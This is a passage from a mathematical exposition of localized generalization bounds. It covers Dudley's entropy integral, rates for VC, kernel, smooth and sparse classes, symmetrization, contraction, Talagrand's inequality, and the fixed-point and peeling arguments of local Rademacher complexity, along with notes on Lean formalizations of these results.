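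We now add these bounds over k. Since N(u) never increases with u, ε_k√(log N(ε_k)) is at most twice the integral of √(log N(u)) from ε_(k+1) to ε_k. Hence

G_n(δ) ≤ (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(u)) du, with u running from 0 to δ/2.

This is a local form of Dudley's entropy integral. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Richard Dudley's 1967 work on Gaussian processes. If we stop the chain at a small scale ε instead of continuing to zero, the integral starts at ε and the bound gains a term of at most 4ε.

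Van de Geer's 1986 proof applies chaining to probabilities instead of expected values. Within each shell, she divides the allowed deviation among the scales and adds their failure probabilities, so she needs no separate concentration inequality for the supremum.

Chaining gives the right rate for many classes, but its constants are large. For linear functions with d coefficients, inserting the covering number of a d-dimensional ball of radius δ into the integral gives G_n(δ) ≤ 9.4δ√(d/n), while the direct calculation gave δ√(d/n). This raises the peeled bound on the squared error from 64σ²d/n to about 5,600σ²d/n.

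With Dudley's bound in place of G_n, the condition σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8 becomes

∫ √(log N(u)) du ≤ √n δ²/(96σ), with the same limits of integration.

Any δ that satisfies this is an upper bound on δ_n.

### Finite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For real-valued functions, it is the VC dimension of the regions under their graphs. A p-dimensional linear space of functions has VC dimension at most p + 2. When the VC dimension is finite and the functions lie between −1 and 1, the covering numbers satisfy N(u) ≤ (A/u)^V, where A is a constant and V is proportional to the VC dimension. Koltchinskii calls these VC-type classes.

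The integral of √(V log(A/u)) from 0 to δ/2 is at most δ√(V log(2A/δ)), provided that the logarithm is at least 1. The condition then becomes

δ² ≥ 9,216σ²V log(2A/δ)/n.

Although δ appears on both sides, it is inside a logarithm on the right. Any solution has δ ≥ 96σ√(V/n), so log(2A/δ) is at most ½ log(A²n/(2,304σ²V)). Substituting this gives

δ_n² ≤ 4,608σ²V log(A²n/(2,304σ²V))/n,

which is of order σ²V log(n/V)/n if A and σ stay constant.

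Linear functions also have finite VC dimension, but their bound has no logarithm. The logarithm comes from using (A/u)^V, which bounds the number of balls needed to cover the whole class, when the integral only requires a cover of F(δ). For linear functions, F(δ) is a ball of radius δ and its covering number depends only on δ/u, so the integral is proportional to δ. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) makes the same point about a mixed class, in which a constant B measures the parametric part of the entropy. An entropy assumption on the local classes reduces the contribution of this part from δ√(B log(e/δ)) to δ√B.

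Some classes, such as the two-parameter breakpoint class in the previous section, lie between these cases. The squared error for that class is of order (log log n)/n, but the VC calculation gives only a bound of order (log n)/n. Van de Geer shows that the number of small balls needed to cover a neighbourhood of the zero function grows like log n.

### Entropy exponent below 2

For richer classes, the entropy grows like a power of 1/u. Suppose that log N(u) ≤ Ku^(−α) for some constant K and an entropy exponent α between 0 and 2. Then √(log N(u)) is at most √K u^(−α/2), which has a finite integral near zero because α/2 is below 1:

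∫ √K u^(−α/2) du = √K (δ/2)^(1−α/2) / (1 − α/2).

Putting this into the condition and collecting the powers of δ gives δ^(1+α/2) ≥ C_α σ√(K/n), where C_α = 96 · 2^(α/2)/(2 − α). Therefore

δ_n² ≤ (C_α² σ²K/n)^(2/(2+α)).

The squared error is of order n^(−2/(2+α)). For monotone functions, α = 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3). Apart from constants, δ_n is the radius δ at which the entropy log N(δ) equals nδ²/σ².

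The gain from localization shrinks as α approaches 2. Dudley's integral at the largest possible radius is a constant for every α below 2, so the global bound is always of order n^(−1/2). The local bound is close to 1/n when α is near 0, but it approaches n^(−1/2) as α approaches 2, and the constant C_α grows without limit.

Van de Geer connects the condition α < 2 with Donsker classes, for which the whole empirical process, multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian process. She notes that, for random inputs, the Donsker property alone makes the estimator's distance from the truth shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

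Classes with exponents below 2 can arise as convex hulls of much simpler classes. According to Koltchinskii, if a VC-type class has covering numbers (A/u)^V, its convex hull has entropy exponent 2V/(V + 2). The calculation above then gives a squared error of order n^(−(V+2)/(2V+2)). Step functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a single threshold have V = 2, because two of them are within u of each other if only a fraction u² of the inputs lies between their thresholds. Their convex hull consists of nondecreasing functions between 0 and 1, and the formula gives α = 1 again. Because the exponent stays below 2 however large V is, the rate remains slightly better than n^(−1/2) even for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, provided that its units form a VC-type class and the absolute values of its output weights sum to at most 1.

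Bounds with these rates can need very large samples to be useful. With α = 1 and K = σ = 1, the bound is (18,432/n)^(2/3), which is above 1 until n reaches 18,432 and is still 0.07 at n = 1,000,000. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* has a peeled bound on the squared distance that is 12,460,032 times the sum of (A/N)^(2/3), (B + 1)log(eN)/N and a term for the confidence level, where N is the number of observations. Since the distance can never exceed 2, this bound is uninformative for fewer than about 59 million observations. Researchers writing proofs of this kind aim for the right exponent and seldom try to reduce the constant.

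### Kernel classes

For kernel methods, we can bound G_n without counting balls. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. It generates a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose norm ‖f‖_H is typically larger for rougher functions. Let F be the functions with ‖f‖_H ≤ ½, so that any two of them differ by a function g with ‖g‖_H ≤ 1.

Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … ≥ μ_n be the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j)/n. An analyst can compute them from the inputs. Write the vector of values g(x_i)/√n in the basis of eigenvectors, with coefficients θ_j. Then ‖g‖_n² = Σ θ_j², while Σ θ_j²/μ_j is at most ‖g‖_H². A function g = f − f* with f in F(δ) therefore satisfies

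Σ θ_j² ≤ δ² and Σ θ_j²/μ_j ≤ 1.

Dividing the left inequality by δ² and adding the other gives Σ θ_j²/min(δ², μ_j) ≤ 2. The noise term of g is (1/√n) Σ θ_jξ_j, where the ξ_j are independent standard normal variables. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it, and taking expectations yields

G_n(δ) ≤ √((2/n) Σ min(δ², μ_j)).

Each eigenvalue above δ² contributes δ², just as a free coefficient does in linear regression. For an eigenvalue μ_j below δ², the norm restricts the coefficient more tightly than the radius does, so the contribution is only μ_j. If exactly d eigenvalues are above δ² and the others are zero, the bound is δ√(2d/n), which is within a factor √2 of the linear case.

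To get a rate, suppose that μ_j ≤ j^(−2β) for some β above ½. About δ^(−1/β) of the values j^(−2β) exceed δ², and comparing the sum with an integral gives

Σ min(δ², μ_j) ≤ cδ^(2−1/β), where c = 2β/(2β − 1).

The condition σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8 now requires δ^(2+1/β) ≥ 128cσ²/n, so

δ_n² ≤ (128cσ²/n)^(2β/(2β+1)).

Van der Laan lists the same exponent. For β = 2 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.24 at n = 1,000 and 0.006 at n = 100,000. These bounds are much more usable than the ones from chaining for monotone functions, partly because the class is smaller and the derivation doesn't use chaining. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, say as e^(−j), only about log(1/δ²) of them exceed δ², and the bound is of order σ²(log n)/n.

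### Smoothness and dimension

Roughly, a function has smoothness β if it has β bounded derivatives. For fractional β, the highest derivative satisfies a Hölder condition, which limits how fast it can vary. If the inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube, we can cut it into cells of side h and approximate the function on each cell by a Taylor polynomial. The error is of order h^β, so accuracy ε requires h of order ε^(1/β), or about ε^(−d/β) cells. Because the polynomials on neighbouring cells must nearly agree, each new cell adds only a bounded amount of entropy. The total entropy is therefore of order ε^(−d/β), a result that van de Geer takes from Kolmogorov and Tihomirov (1959).

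So α = d/β. For α below 2, the squared error is of order

n^(−2/(2+d/β)) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Van de Geer observes that this matches the optimal rate Charles Stone found in 1982 for a related problem. The exponent depends only on the ratio β/d, so a function of ten variables needs smoothness 20 to have the same rate as a function of one variable with smoothness 2.

When β = 2, the rate is n^(−4/5) for d = 1 and n^(−2/7) for d = 10. Halving the squared error takes 2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 2^(7/2) ≈ 11.3 times as much in ten. Halving the root mean square error takes about 5.7 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten. Ignoring constants, 10,000 observations in one dimension reduce the squared error to about 0.0006. Reaching the same level in ten dimensions would take about 160 billion observations.

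The figures for ten dimensions use the optimal rate, which we have not proved for least squares. With β = 2 and d = 10, α is 5 and Dudley's integral diverges at zero. Van der Laan notes that the standard remedy is to start the integral above zero. For least squares over the whole class, this gives a rate of only n^(−1/5). At that rate, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data.

### Classes that are not star-shaped

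The critical radius argument assumed that F is star-shaped around f*. Neural networks of a fixed size generally violate this assumption, because the average of two networks usually needs a larger network. We can repair the proof by replacing F inside the supremum Z(r) with its star hull around f*, which contains every segment from f* to a member of F. This replacement can increase Z(r) but never decrease it. The analyst still minimizes the empirical risk over F alone.

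Van der Laan proves that this adds little entropy. After subtracting f*, every function in the hull has the form th, where h is one of the differences f − f* and t is between 0 and 1. To approximate th, take the nearest centre to h and round t to a grid. If the differences are bounded by M, a grid of at most 1 + ⌈4M/ε⌉ points is fine enough, which gives

log N(ε, hull) ≤ log N(ε/4, F) + log(1 + ⌈4M/ε⌉).

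The shrinking factor t thus adds about as much to the entropy as one extra parameter would. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the added term is log 401, or about 6. For a class with entropy ε^(−α), the extra logarithm does not affect the rate, and replacing ε with ε/4 changes only the constant.

In small parametric classes, using the hull can noticeably loosen the bound. It adds a term of order (log n)/n to van der Laan's general bound, which is larger than a rate of 1/n. The hull also contains shrunken copies of members of F that are far from f*. A good cover of F(δ) does not cover these copies, so the logarithm that local covers removed can return. Van der Laan points out that if only the asymptotic rate matters, one can avoid this by applying a peeling theorem directly to the original class.

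For a network with W weights between −b and b, suppose that changing each weight by at most t changes the output by at most Λt. A grid of weights then gives N(ε) ≤ (1 + bΛ/ε)^W. This has the VC-type form with V = W, so the squared error is of order σ²W(log n)/n for a fixed architecture. The sensitivity Λ can grow exponentially with depth, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. The bound assumes that some network of the chosen size equals f* and that training finds the exact minimizer.

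### Rates for common classes

The table leaves out constants and σ. In the sparse class, at most s of p coefficients differ from zero.

| Class | Entropy at scale ε | Squared error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, d coefficients | d log(1 + 2δ/ε), within radius δ | d/n | Zhang and colleagues |
| Sparse linear | s log(ep/(sε)) | s log(ep/s)/n | van der Laan |
| VC dimension V | V log(1/ε) | V log(n/V)/n | van der Laan |
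| Neural network, W weights | W log(1 + bΛ/ε) | W(log n)/n | Grid argument above |
| Monotone, one input | 1/ε | n^(−2/3) | van de Geer |
| Bounded variation, one input | 1/ε | n^(−2/3) | van der Laan |
| Smoothness β, d inputs, d < 2β | ε^(−d/β) | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | van de Geer |
| Kernel, eigenvalues j^(−2β) | Not used | n^(−2β/(2β+1)) | van der Laan |

If only s of the p coefficients are nonzero, s log(ep/s) replaces p in the bound. With p = 10,000 and s = 10, this is about 79, so the bound is comparable to that for an ordinary linear regression with 79 coefficients. The logarithm accounts for not knowing which ten coefficients are nonzero.

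A function of one variable has bounded variation if its total rise and fall is limited. Any such function is the difference of two monotone functions, which is why the two classes have the same rate. For d variables, van der Laan gives the rate n^(−2/3)(log n)^(4(d−1)/3) under a limit on the Hardy–Krause variation, which also restricts how the variables interact. The dimension appears only in the power of the logarithm, but that power is 12 when d = 10. Ignoring constants, the product then stays below 1 only once n exceeds about 10^34.

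### Machine-checked versions

Zhang and colleagues, who formalized Gaussian concentration (see the previous section), also formalized Dudley's integral in Lean 4, including a local version for star-shaped classes. The local version has the constant 24√2 instead of 12 and integrates up to 2δ. They combined it with a critical-radius theorem to obtain an error of order σ²r/n for linear regression, where r is the rank of the matrix of inputs. They also applied it to linear regression in which the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most R. There the entropy is of order (R²/ε²) log d, which is the boundary case α = 2, and the squared error is of order R√((log d)/n).

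The work took about 500 hours of supervised use of an AI agent. Human reviewers caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of the agent's own checks. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the integral of a non-monotone function. The chaining proof can compare its sum with an integral only because N(u) never increases with u.

Sonoda and colleagues formalized in Lean the version of Dudley's bound whose integral starts at ε > 0, with the same constants 4 and 12 as above. This version bounds the Rademacher complexity of a whole class on a given sample, so by itself it does not give the faster local rates. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, the entry for their code in Lean's package index, Reservoir, also lists kernel bounds that depend on the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.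 The kernel formula above reduces to a bound of this type when δ² exceeds every eigenvalue.

Other Lean projects contain some of the same tools. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) uses covering numbers and chaining to prove that random paths are continuous. It also notes that if the centres of the balls must lie in the set being covered, covering a subset can take more balls than covering the whole set, but never more than covering the whole set with balls of half the radius. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) cites a Lean formalization of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, under which a set of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Reservoir also lists StatsMLlib, a library with modules for metric entropy, chaining and localized least squares.

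## How does the argument extend to new inputs and other loss functions?

So far the inputs have been fixed, the noise has been Gaussian, and we have measured the error at those same inputs. People who fit a model usually care about its error on new inputs, and many use a loss other than squared loss. The whole observation Z_i is then random, and there is no separate noise vector to which Gaussian concentration could apply.

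The basic inequality still holds. Write g = ℓ_f − ℓ_f0 for the loss difference of f, so that Pg is the excess risk of f, and let ĝ be the loss difference of f̂. Since P_nĝ ≤ 0,

Pĝ ≤ (P − P_n)ĝ.

We therefore need to bound the supremum of (P − P_n)g over the loss differences near zero, starting with its mean.

### Random signs in place of Gaussian noise

Let ε_1, …, ε_n be Rademacher variables that are independent of the data. In symbols, the Rademacher complexity of a class G is

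ℜ(G) = E sup { (1/n) Σ ε_i g(Z_i) : g in G }.

Symmetrization is the inequality E sup (P − P_n)g ≤ 2ℜ(G). The proof uses a second, independent sample Z′_1, …, Z′_n from the same distribution. The true mean Pg is the expected average of g over this second sample, and moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the bound. So E sup (P − P_n)g is at most the expected supremum of (1/n) Σ (g(Z′_i) − g(Z_i)). Swapping Z_i with Z′_i reverses the sign of one term without changing the joint distribution, so multiplying each term by the random sign ε_i leaves the expected supremum unchanged. This supremum is at most the sum of two suprema, one for each sample, and each has expected value ℜ(G).

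Koltchinskii quotes a converse to the inequality. For functions with mean zero, the expected supremum of |(P_n − P)g| is at least half the Rademacher complexity, provided the complexity is also defined with absolute values. For such classes, the symmetrization bound therefore overstates the expected supremum by a factor of at most 4.

Once we hold the sample fixed, only the signs are random, and their sums have tails no heavier than those of Gaussian sums with the same variance. The chaining argument of the previous section then works unchanged, with distances measured in the empirical norm.

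### Contraction: from losses back to functions

Entropy bounds usually concern F, not the losses. Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, so that changing f(X) by u changes the loss by at most L|u|. Contraction, a result of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, states that for any subset A of F

ℜ{ℓ_f − ℓ_f0 : f in A} ≤ L ℜ{f − f0 : f in A}.

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Subtracting the fixed functions ℓ_f0 and f0 has no effect on either side, because each sign has mean zero. Take L = 1, fix the data and all signs except ε_1, and let a(f) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging the supremum over ε_1 = +1 and ε_1 = −1 gives

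½ sup { a(f) + a(h) + ℓ_f(Z_1) − ℓ_h(Z_1) : f, h in A }.

The difference between the two losses is at most |f(X_1) − h(X_1)|. Exchanging f and h leaves a(f) + a(h) unchanged, so we can let f be the function with the larger value at X_1 and drop the absolute value. This gives the average we would have had with f(X_1) in place of ℓ_f(Z_1). Doing the same for the other n − 1 observations completes the proof.

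The squared loss has L = 2 if |f(X) − Y| is at most 1, but it has no finite L if the responses are unbounded. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(f(X))) − Y f(X) with Y equal to 0 or 1, has L = 1. Classification error is not continuous, but if f and Y take only the values +1 and −1, it equals |f(X) − Y|/2, so L = ½.

### Talagrand's inequality and its variance term

Let S be the supremum of (P − P_n)g over a class G. Suppose that every g in G has variance at most r and takes its values in an interval of length c. Talagrand's inequality bounds how far S exceeds its mean. In the version that Olivier Bousquet proved in 2002, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x),

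S ≤ E S + √(2x(r + 2c E S)/n) + cx/(3n).

For a single function, E S = 0 and the inequality is Bernstein's with a slightly smaller last term. For a class of functions, it has the same form, with r as the largest variance in the class. As in the Gaussian case, the richness of the class affects the bound only through the mean, E S.

To get a more convenient form, split the square root into √(2rx/n) and 2√(cx E S/n). The second part is at most θE S + cx/(θn) for any θ > 0. Symmetrization then gives

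S ≤ 2(1 + θ)ℜ(G) + √(2rx/n) + c(1/3 + 1/θ)x/n.

Bartlett and colleagues use this deviation bound in all their main proofs, but they point out that it is not useful for the whole class. Let c = 1, n = 10,000 and x = 3, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence. Without further information, we know only that r is at most 1/4, the largest variance possible on an interval of length 1, so the variance term √(2rx/n) can be as large as 0.012. The bounded difference inequality is simpler and uses only the fact that changing one observation moves S by at most c/n. It gives a deviation of c√(x/(2n)), which is also 0.012, and has no other terms.

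On a shell where the variance is at most 0.0001, the variance term falls to 0.00024. With θ = 1, the last term is 0.0004, so their sum is about a nineteenth of the global deviation. The bounded difference inequality would still give 0.012, because the range of the functions does not necessarily shrink with their variance.

### Sub-root functions

Let T(g) be an upper bound on the variance of g, such as Pg². The local Rademacher complexity at level r is ℜ{g in G : T(g) ≤ r}. The level r corresponds to a squared distance, unlike the radius δ in the fixed-design proof.

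In that proof, star-shapedness ensured that the local complexity grew at most linearly with the distance. The corresponding requirement here is a sub-root function ψ that bounds the local complexity from above. A sub-root function is nonnegative and nondecreasing, and ψ(r)/√r is nonincreasing. Unless ψ is zero everywhere, the ratio ψ(r)/r falls strictly from infinity to zero, so there is exactly one positive r* with ψ(r*) = r*. This fixed point plays the part of δ_n². Two consequences follow directly from the definition:

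ψ(βr) ≤ √β ψ(r) for β ≥ 1, and ψ(r) ≤ √(r r*) for r ≥ r*.

If G is star-shaped around zero and T(tg) ≤ t²T(g) for t between 0 and 1, the local complexity is sub-root. Otherwise, one can often use a sub-root upper bound, such as Dudley's integral. For functions in a d-dimensional linear space with T(g) = Pg², the local complexity is at most √(rd/n), which has the fixed point r = d/n.

### Weighting and peeling

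We now take the variance condition as given, in the form

Var(g) ≤ T(g) ≤ B Pg for every g in G,

and leave the question of when it holds to the next section. Let ψ be a sub-root function with ψ(r) ≥ Bℜ{g in G : T(g) ≤ r} for every r ≥ r*. The first part of Theorem 3.3 of Bartlett and colleagues states that for any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every g in G satisfies

Pg ≤ (K/(K − 1)) max(P_n g, 0) + 704K r*/B + (11c + 26BK)x/n.

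(They write P_n g without the maximum, which their proof supports only when P_n g is not negative.)

The proof scales down the functions with large variance so that one application of the deviation bound covers the whole class. Fix r ≥ r*. For each g, let w(g) be the smallest of r, 4r, 16r, ... that is at least T(g), and replace g by (r/w(g))g. Functions with T(g) ≤ r don't change. If 4^(k−1) r < T(g) ≤ 4^k r, we divide g by 4^k, which divides its variance by 16^k. The variance was at most 4^k r, so it is now at most r.

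Let S be the supremum of P − P_n over the scaled functions. To bound their Rademacher complexity, we peel: shell k contains the functions with T(g) between 4^(k−1) r and 4^k r. The zero function is the loss difference of f0, so it belongs to each set {T(g) ≤ 4^k r}, and the supremum over each of these sets is at least zero. The supremum over all the scaled functions is therefore at most the sum of the suprema for the separate levels. Bartlett and colleagues give shell k the factor 4^(−(k−1)), which is larger than necessary, and obtain

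ℜ(scaled class) ≤ (1/B) [ψ(r) + ψ(4r) + ψ(16r)/4 + ψ(64r)/16 + …].

The sub-root property gives ψ(4^k r) ≤ 2^k ψ(r), so the bracket is at most ψ(r)(1 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …) = 5ψ(r), and the complexity of the scaled class is at most 5ψ(r)/B. Distant shells contribute little because the local complexity at most doubles from one shell to the next, while the weight falls by a factor of 4.

Since ψ(r) ≤ √(r r*), the deviation bound becomes S ≤ A√r + C, where

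A = 10(1 + θ)√r*/B + √(2x/n) and C = c(1/3 + 1/θ)x/n.

We choose r so that A√r + C = r/(4BK). A solution exists because the right-hand side grows faster in r, and this solution is larger than r*. Multiplying by 4BK and using 4BKA√r ≤ r/2 + 8B²K²A² gives r ≤ 16B²K²A² + 8BKC, or

r/(4BK) ≤ 4BKA² + 2C.

We now undo the scaling. If T(g) ≤ r, then Pg ≤ P_n g + S ≤ P_n g + r/(4BK). If g is in shell k, multiplying by 4^k gives Pg ≤ P_n g + 4^k S. Since 4^k r is less than 4T(g), 4^k S is at most T(g)/(BK), which is at most Pg/K by the variance condition. Subtracting Pg/K from both sides and rearranging gives Pg ≤ (K/(K − 1))P_n g. If f̂ were in a shell, then Pĝ ≤ 0 would follow, because P_nĝ ≤ 0. But Pĝ is at least T(ĝ)/B, which is positive in every shell, so f̂ cannot lie in any of them.

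With θ = 1/10, expanding 4BKA² gives the constants 704 and 26. The term 2C is about 21cx/n, but the theorem has 11cx/n because the published proof drops the factor 2 in its last step. The theorem's constants are still valid because a tighter calculation gives smaller ones. The exact factor for shell k is 4^(−k), so the series sums to 2ψ(r)/B instead of 5ψ(r)/B. Taking θ = 1/4 then gives 200, 16 and 9 in place of 704, 26 and 11.

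In the least-squares proof, we applied peeling to the failure probability and added a term for each shell. Here we applied peeling to the mean and used Talagrand's inequality once, so the failure probability is e^(−x) regardless of the number of shells.

### The excess-risk bound

To apply the theorem to f̂, let the loss have Lipschitz constant L, and suppose that ‖f − f0‖² ≤ B(R(f) − R(f0)) for every f in F. For squared loss over a convex class, this holds with B = 1. The variance of the loss difference is at most T(g) = L²‖f − f0‖², which is at most BL² times the excess risk. So BL² takes the place of B in the theorem. Contraction replaces the loss differences by functions in F. Let ψ be a sub-root function with

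ψ(r) ≥ BL ℜ{f in F : ‖f − f0‖² ≤ r},

and let r* be its fixed point. Taking K close to 1, we find that with probability at least 1 − e^(−x)

R(f̂) − R(f0) ≤ 705r*/B + (11c + 27BL²)x/n.

This is Corollary 5.3 of Bartlett and colleagues, except for where L appears. They write the constraint as L²‖f − f0‖² ≤ r and the last term as (11L + 27B)x/n, because they apply the theorem with B instead of BL². The leading terms agree when L = 1.

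For linear regression with d coefficients and |f(X) − Y| ≤ 1, L = 2 and B = 1. We can take ψ(r) = 2√(rd/n), so r* = 4d/n and the leading term is 2,820d/n. The excess risk cannot exceed 1, so with d = 10 the bound is uninformative until n passes 28,200. The constants from the exact weights reduce the leading term to 800d/n. Both are far above the 64σ²d/n from the fixed-design proof, where σ² could be at most 1 under the same restriction on the responses.

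F need not contain the regression function. For convex F and responses between 0 and 1, Koltchinskii bounds ‖f̂ − f*‖² by the smallest value of ‖f − f*‖² over f in F, plus a constant times the sum of a fixed point and (x + 1)/n. The constant multiplies only the estimation error, so the approximation error has coefficient 1.

### Why the star hull lowers the constant

The second part of Theorem 3.3 reduces the leading constant from 704 to 6. It assumes T(tg) ≤ t²T(g) for t between 0 and 1 and requires ψ to bound the local complexity of the star hull of G around zero, which contains every function tg.

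If T(g) > r, we can now replace g by h = (r/T(g))g. Then T(h) ≤ r²/T(g) < r, so h belongs to the part of the hull where T is at most r. All the scaled functions lie in this one set, whose complexity is at most ψ(r)/B, so there is no series to sum and the factor 5 disappears. The weight is now T(g) rather than a number up to four times as large, so S only has to be below r/(BK) rather than r/(4BK).

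The bound contains A², and A includes a factor of 5, so removing that factor divides the leading constant by 25. Using the exact weight divides it by another 4, which reduces it from 704 to 7.04. The steps of the published proof also give 7.04, although the printed theorem has 6. The shortcut for least squares used the same scaling.

This does not help with Corollary 5.3, because the class of loss differences is generally not star-shaped, even if F is convex. Shrinking a loss difference by a factor t does not usually produce the loss difference of another function in F. Contraction then no longer gives a bound in terms of the local complexity of F. Bartlett and colleagues remark that the constant 705 in the corollary would have been 7 if they could have used the second part.

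Van der Laan avoids the difficulty by bounding the entropy of the star hull of the loss differences. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, a cover of F at scale ε/L gives a cover of the loss differences at scale ε, and taking the hull adds only a logarithmic term to the entropy. The resulting excess-risk bound has the same form as the corollary's, but with an unspecified universal constant.

### Iterative localization

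Koltchinskii's iterative argument, sketched in the first section, reaches a fixed point without dividing the class into shells. In its explicit form, it uses the function

U(δ) = C [φ_n(δ) + D(δ)√(x/n) + x/n].

Here φ_n(δ) is the expected supremum of |(P_n − P)(ℓ_f − ℓ_h)| over all pairs f and h with excess risk at most δ. D(δ) is the largest distance between two such losses in the population norm, and C is a constant.

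The levels 1, U(1), U(U(1)) and so on depend on P but not on the sample, so Talagrand's inequality applies at each of them with failure probability e^(−x). The total failure probability over N rounds is at most Ne^(−x).

Few rounds are needed. If U is sub-root with fixed point r*, then U(δ)/r* ≤ √(δ/r*), so each round at least halves the logarithm of the ratio between the current level and r*. The level is within a factor of 2 of r* after log₂ log₂(1/r*) rounds, rounded up. This is 4 rounds for r* = 0.0001 and 5 for r* = 0.00000001.

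Koltchinskii also proves two bounds by peeling, with shells based on excess risk. The first applies Talagrand's inequality to each shell separately, so its failure probability increases with the number of shells. The second combines the shells into a weighted class, as in the proof above, but needs a growth condition on φ_n and D similar to the sub-root property. The table compares the two failure probabilities at level δ = 0.0001, with each shell boundary twice the previous one.

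| Method | Failure probability | At δ = 0.0001 | x for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate event for each shell | log₂(2/δ) e^(−x) | 14.3e^(−x) | 5.7 |
| Iterative localization | Ne^(−x) | 4e^(−x) | 4.4 |
| Weighted class | e^(−x) | e^(−x) | 3.0 |

As in the lemma for random radii, the number of shells adds only about log log n to x. Koltchinskii notes that this seldom changes the rate, because the fixed point is usually larger than (log log n)/n. The added term matters when the fixed point is of order 1/n, as for linear functions with a fixed number of coefficients.

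The iterative argument only locates f̂, but peeling also gives information about other functions. Koltchinskii shows that, on the same event, every function with excess risk above the critical level has an empirical excess risk, R_n(f) − R_n(f̂), between one half and three halves of its true excess risk.

### From the empirical norm to the population norm

The excess-risk bound above does not cover regression with Gaussian noise, because the squared loss is then not Lipschitz. We can bound ‖f̂ − f*‖_n by holding the random inputs fixed and applying the earlier least-squares proof, but we still need to bound the population norm ‖f̂ − f*‖.

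The two norms can differ greatly for functions that are close to zero in the population norm. Let h equal 1 on a set of inputs with probability x/n and 0 elsewhere. With probability (1 − x/n)^n, or about e^(−x), no sample point falls in this set, and then ‖h‖_n = 0 although ‖h‖² = x/n. A rich class may contain a function that is also zero at every sample point but has a much larger population norm. Van der Laan describes the critical radius as the scale at which the two norms begin to be comparable.

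Lemma 3.6 of Bartlett and colleagues makes this precise. Let H be a star-shaped class around zero whose functions take values between −1 and 1, and suppose that

r ≥ 20ℜ{h in H : ‖h‖² ≤ r} + 26x/n.

Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every h in H with ‖h‖_n² ≤ r has ‖h‖² ≤ 2r.

The proof applies the deviation bound to the squares h², scaled by r/max(‖h‖², r). The scaled squares lie between 0 and 1 and have variance at most r. On [−1, 1], squaring is Lipschitz with constant 2, so by contraction their complexity is at most 2ℜ{h in H : ‖h‖² ≤ r}. With θ = 1/4, the supremum of P − P_n over the scaled squares is at most r/2. For a function with ‖h‖² > r, this means that ‖h‖² − ‖h‖_n² ≤ ‖h‖²/2. Hence every h in H satisfies

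‖h‖² ≤ max(r, 2‖h‖_n²).

Now let F be a convex class of functions with values between 0 and 1 that contains f*, and apply this to the differences h = f − f*. Together with the peeled bound for fixed inputs, it gives

‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ max(r, 2δ_n², 256σ² log(2/η)/n)

with probability at least 1 − η − e^(−x), where δ_n now depends on the sampled inputs. The responses can be unbounded, since the comparison of norms involves only the functions.

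For d coefficients, r must satisfy r ≥ 20√(rd/n) + 26x/n. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and x = 3, the smallest such r is 0.042, while twice the peeled bound for σ = 1 is 0.013. So the comparison of norms determines the result, and reducing the noise would not help because r does not depend on σ.

We also need the reverse comparison to carry the rates of the previous section over to random inputs. The local complexity is defined over functions with bounded population norm, but chaining for a given sample uses the empirical norm. Corollary 2.2 of Bartlett and colleagues covers functions with values between −b and b. If r ≥ 10bℜ{f : ‖f‖² ≤ r} + 11b²x/n, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every f in the class with ‖f‖² ≤ r has ‖f‖_n² ≤ 2r. The class need not be star-shaped, because the deviation bound only has to hold on one ball. Dudley's integral up to √(2r) then bounds the local complexity.

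With this step, Bartlett and colleagues obtain a fixed point of order V log(n/V)/n for classifiers with VC dimension V. Koltchinskii's calculation gives n^(−2/(2+α)) under a suitable bound on the empirical entropy with exponent α below 2. Both rates match those for fixed inputs. For kernel classes, the eigenvalues of the kernel's integral operator under the input distribution replace the eigenvalues of the sample matrix. Shahar Mendelson proved that the resulting bound on the local complexity is also a lower bound, up to a constant, when r and the largest eigenvalue are both at least 1/n.

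A result of Guédon and colleagues (2007) gives a sharper comparison of the norms than contraction does, as van de Geer (2013) shows in *On the uniform convergence of empirical norms and inner products*. It uses a stronger form of entropy, in which the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any sample point. If a class is bounded by 1 and has entropy exponent α below 2 in this sense, then over its functions with ‖f‖ ≤ R, contraction bounds the largest difference between ‖f‖_n² and ‖f‖² by R^(1−α/2)/√n, ignoring constants, whereas the sharper result gives R/√n + 1/n.

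For Lipschitz functions of one variable, α = 1. With n = 1,000,000 and R = 0.01, the contraction bound is 0.0001, which equals R², so it only just makes the norms comparable. The sharper method gives a bound of 0.000011. In general, contraction makes the norms comparable down to a squared distance of order n^(−2/(2+α)). This is the same order as δ_n² when σ is constant, so using contraction does not worsen the rate for least squares. The sharper method makes the norms comparable down to squared distances of order 1/n, so when the noise is small, the comparison of norms need not dominate the error bound for such classes.

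## What must hold of the loss and the function class for fast rates?

The excess-risk bound in the previous section assumed the variance condition, Var(ℓ_f − ℓ_f0) ≤ B(R(f) − R(f0)) for every f in F. It rules out any function whose loss differs greatly from that of f0 on individual observations but is almost as small on average.

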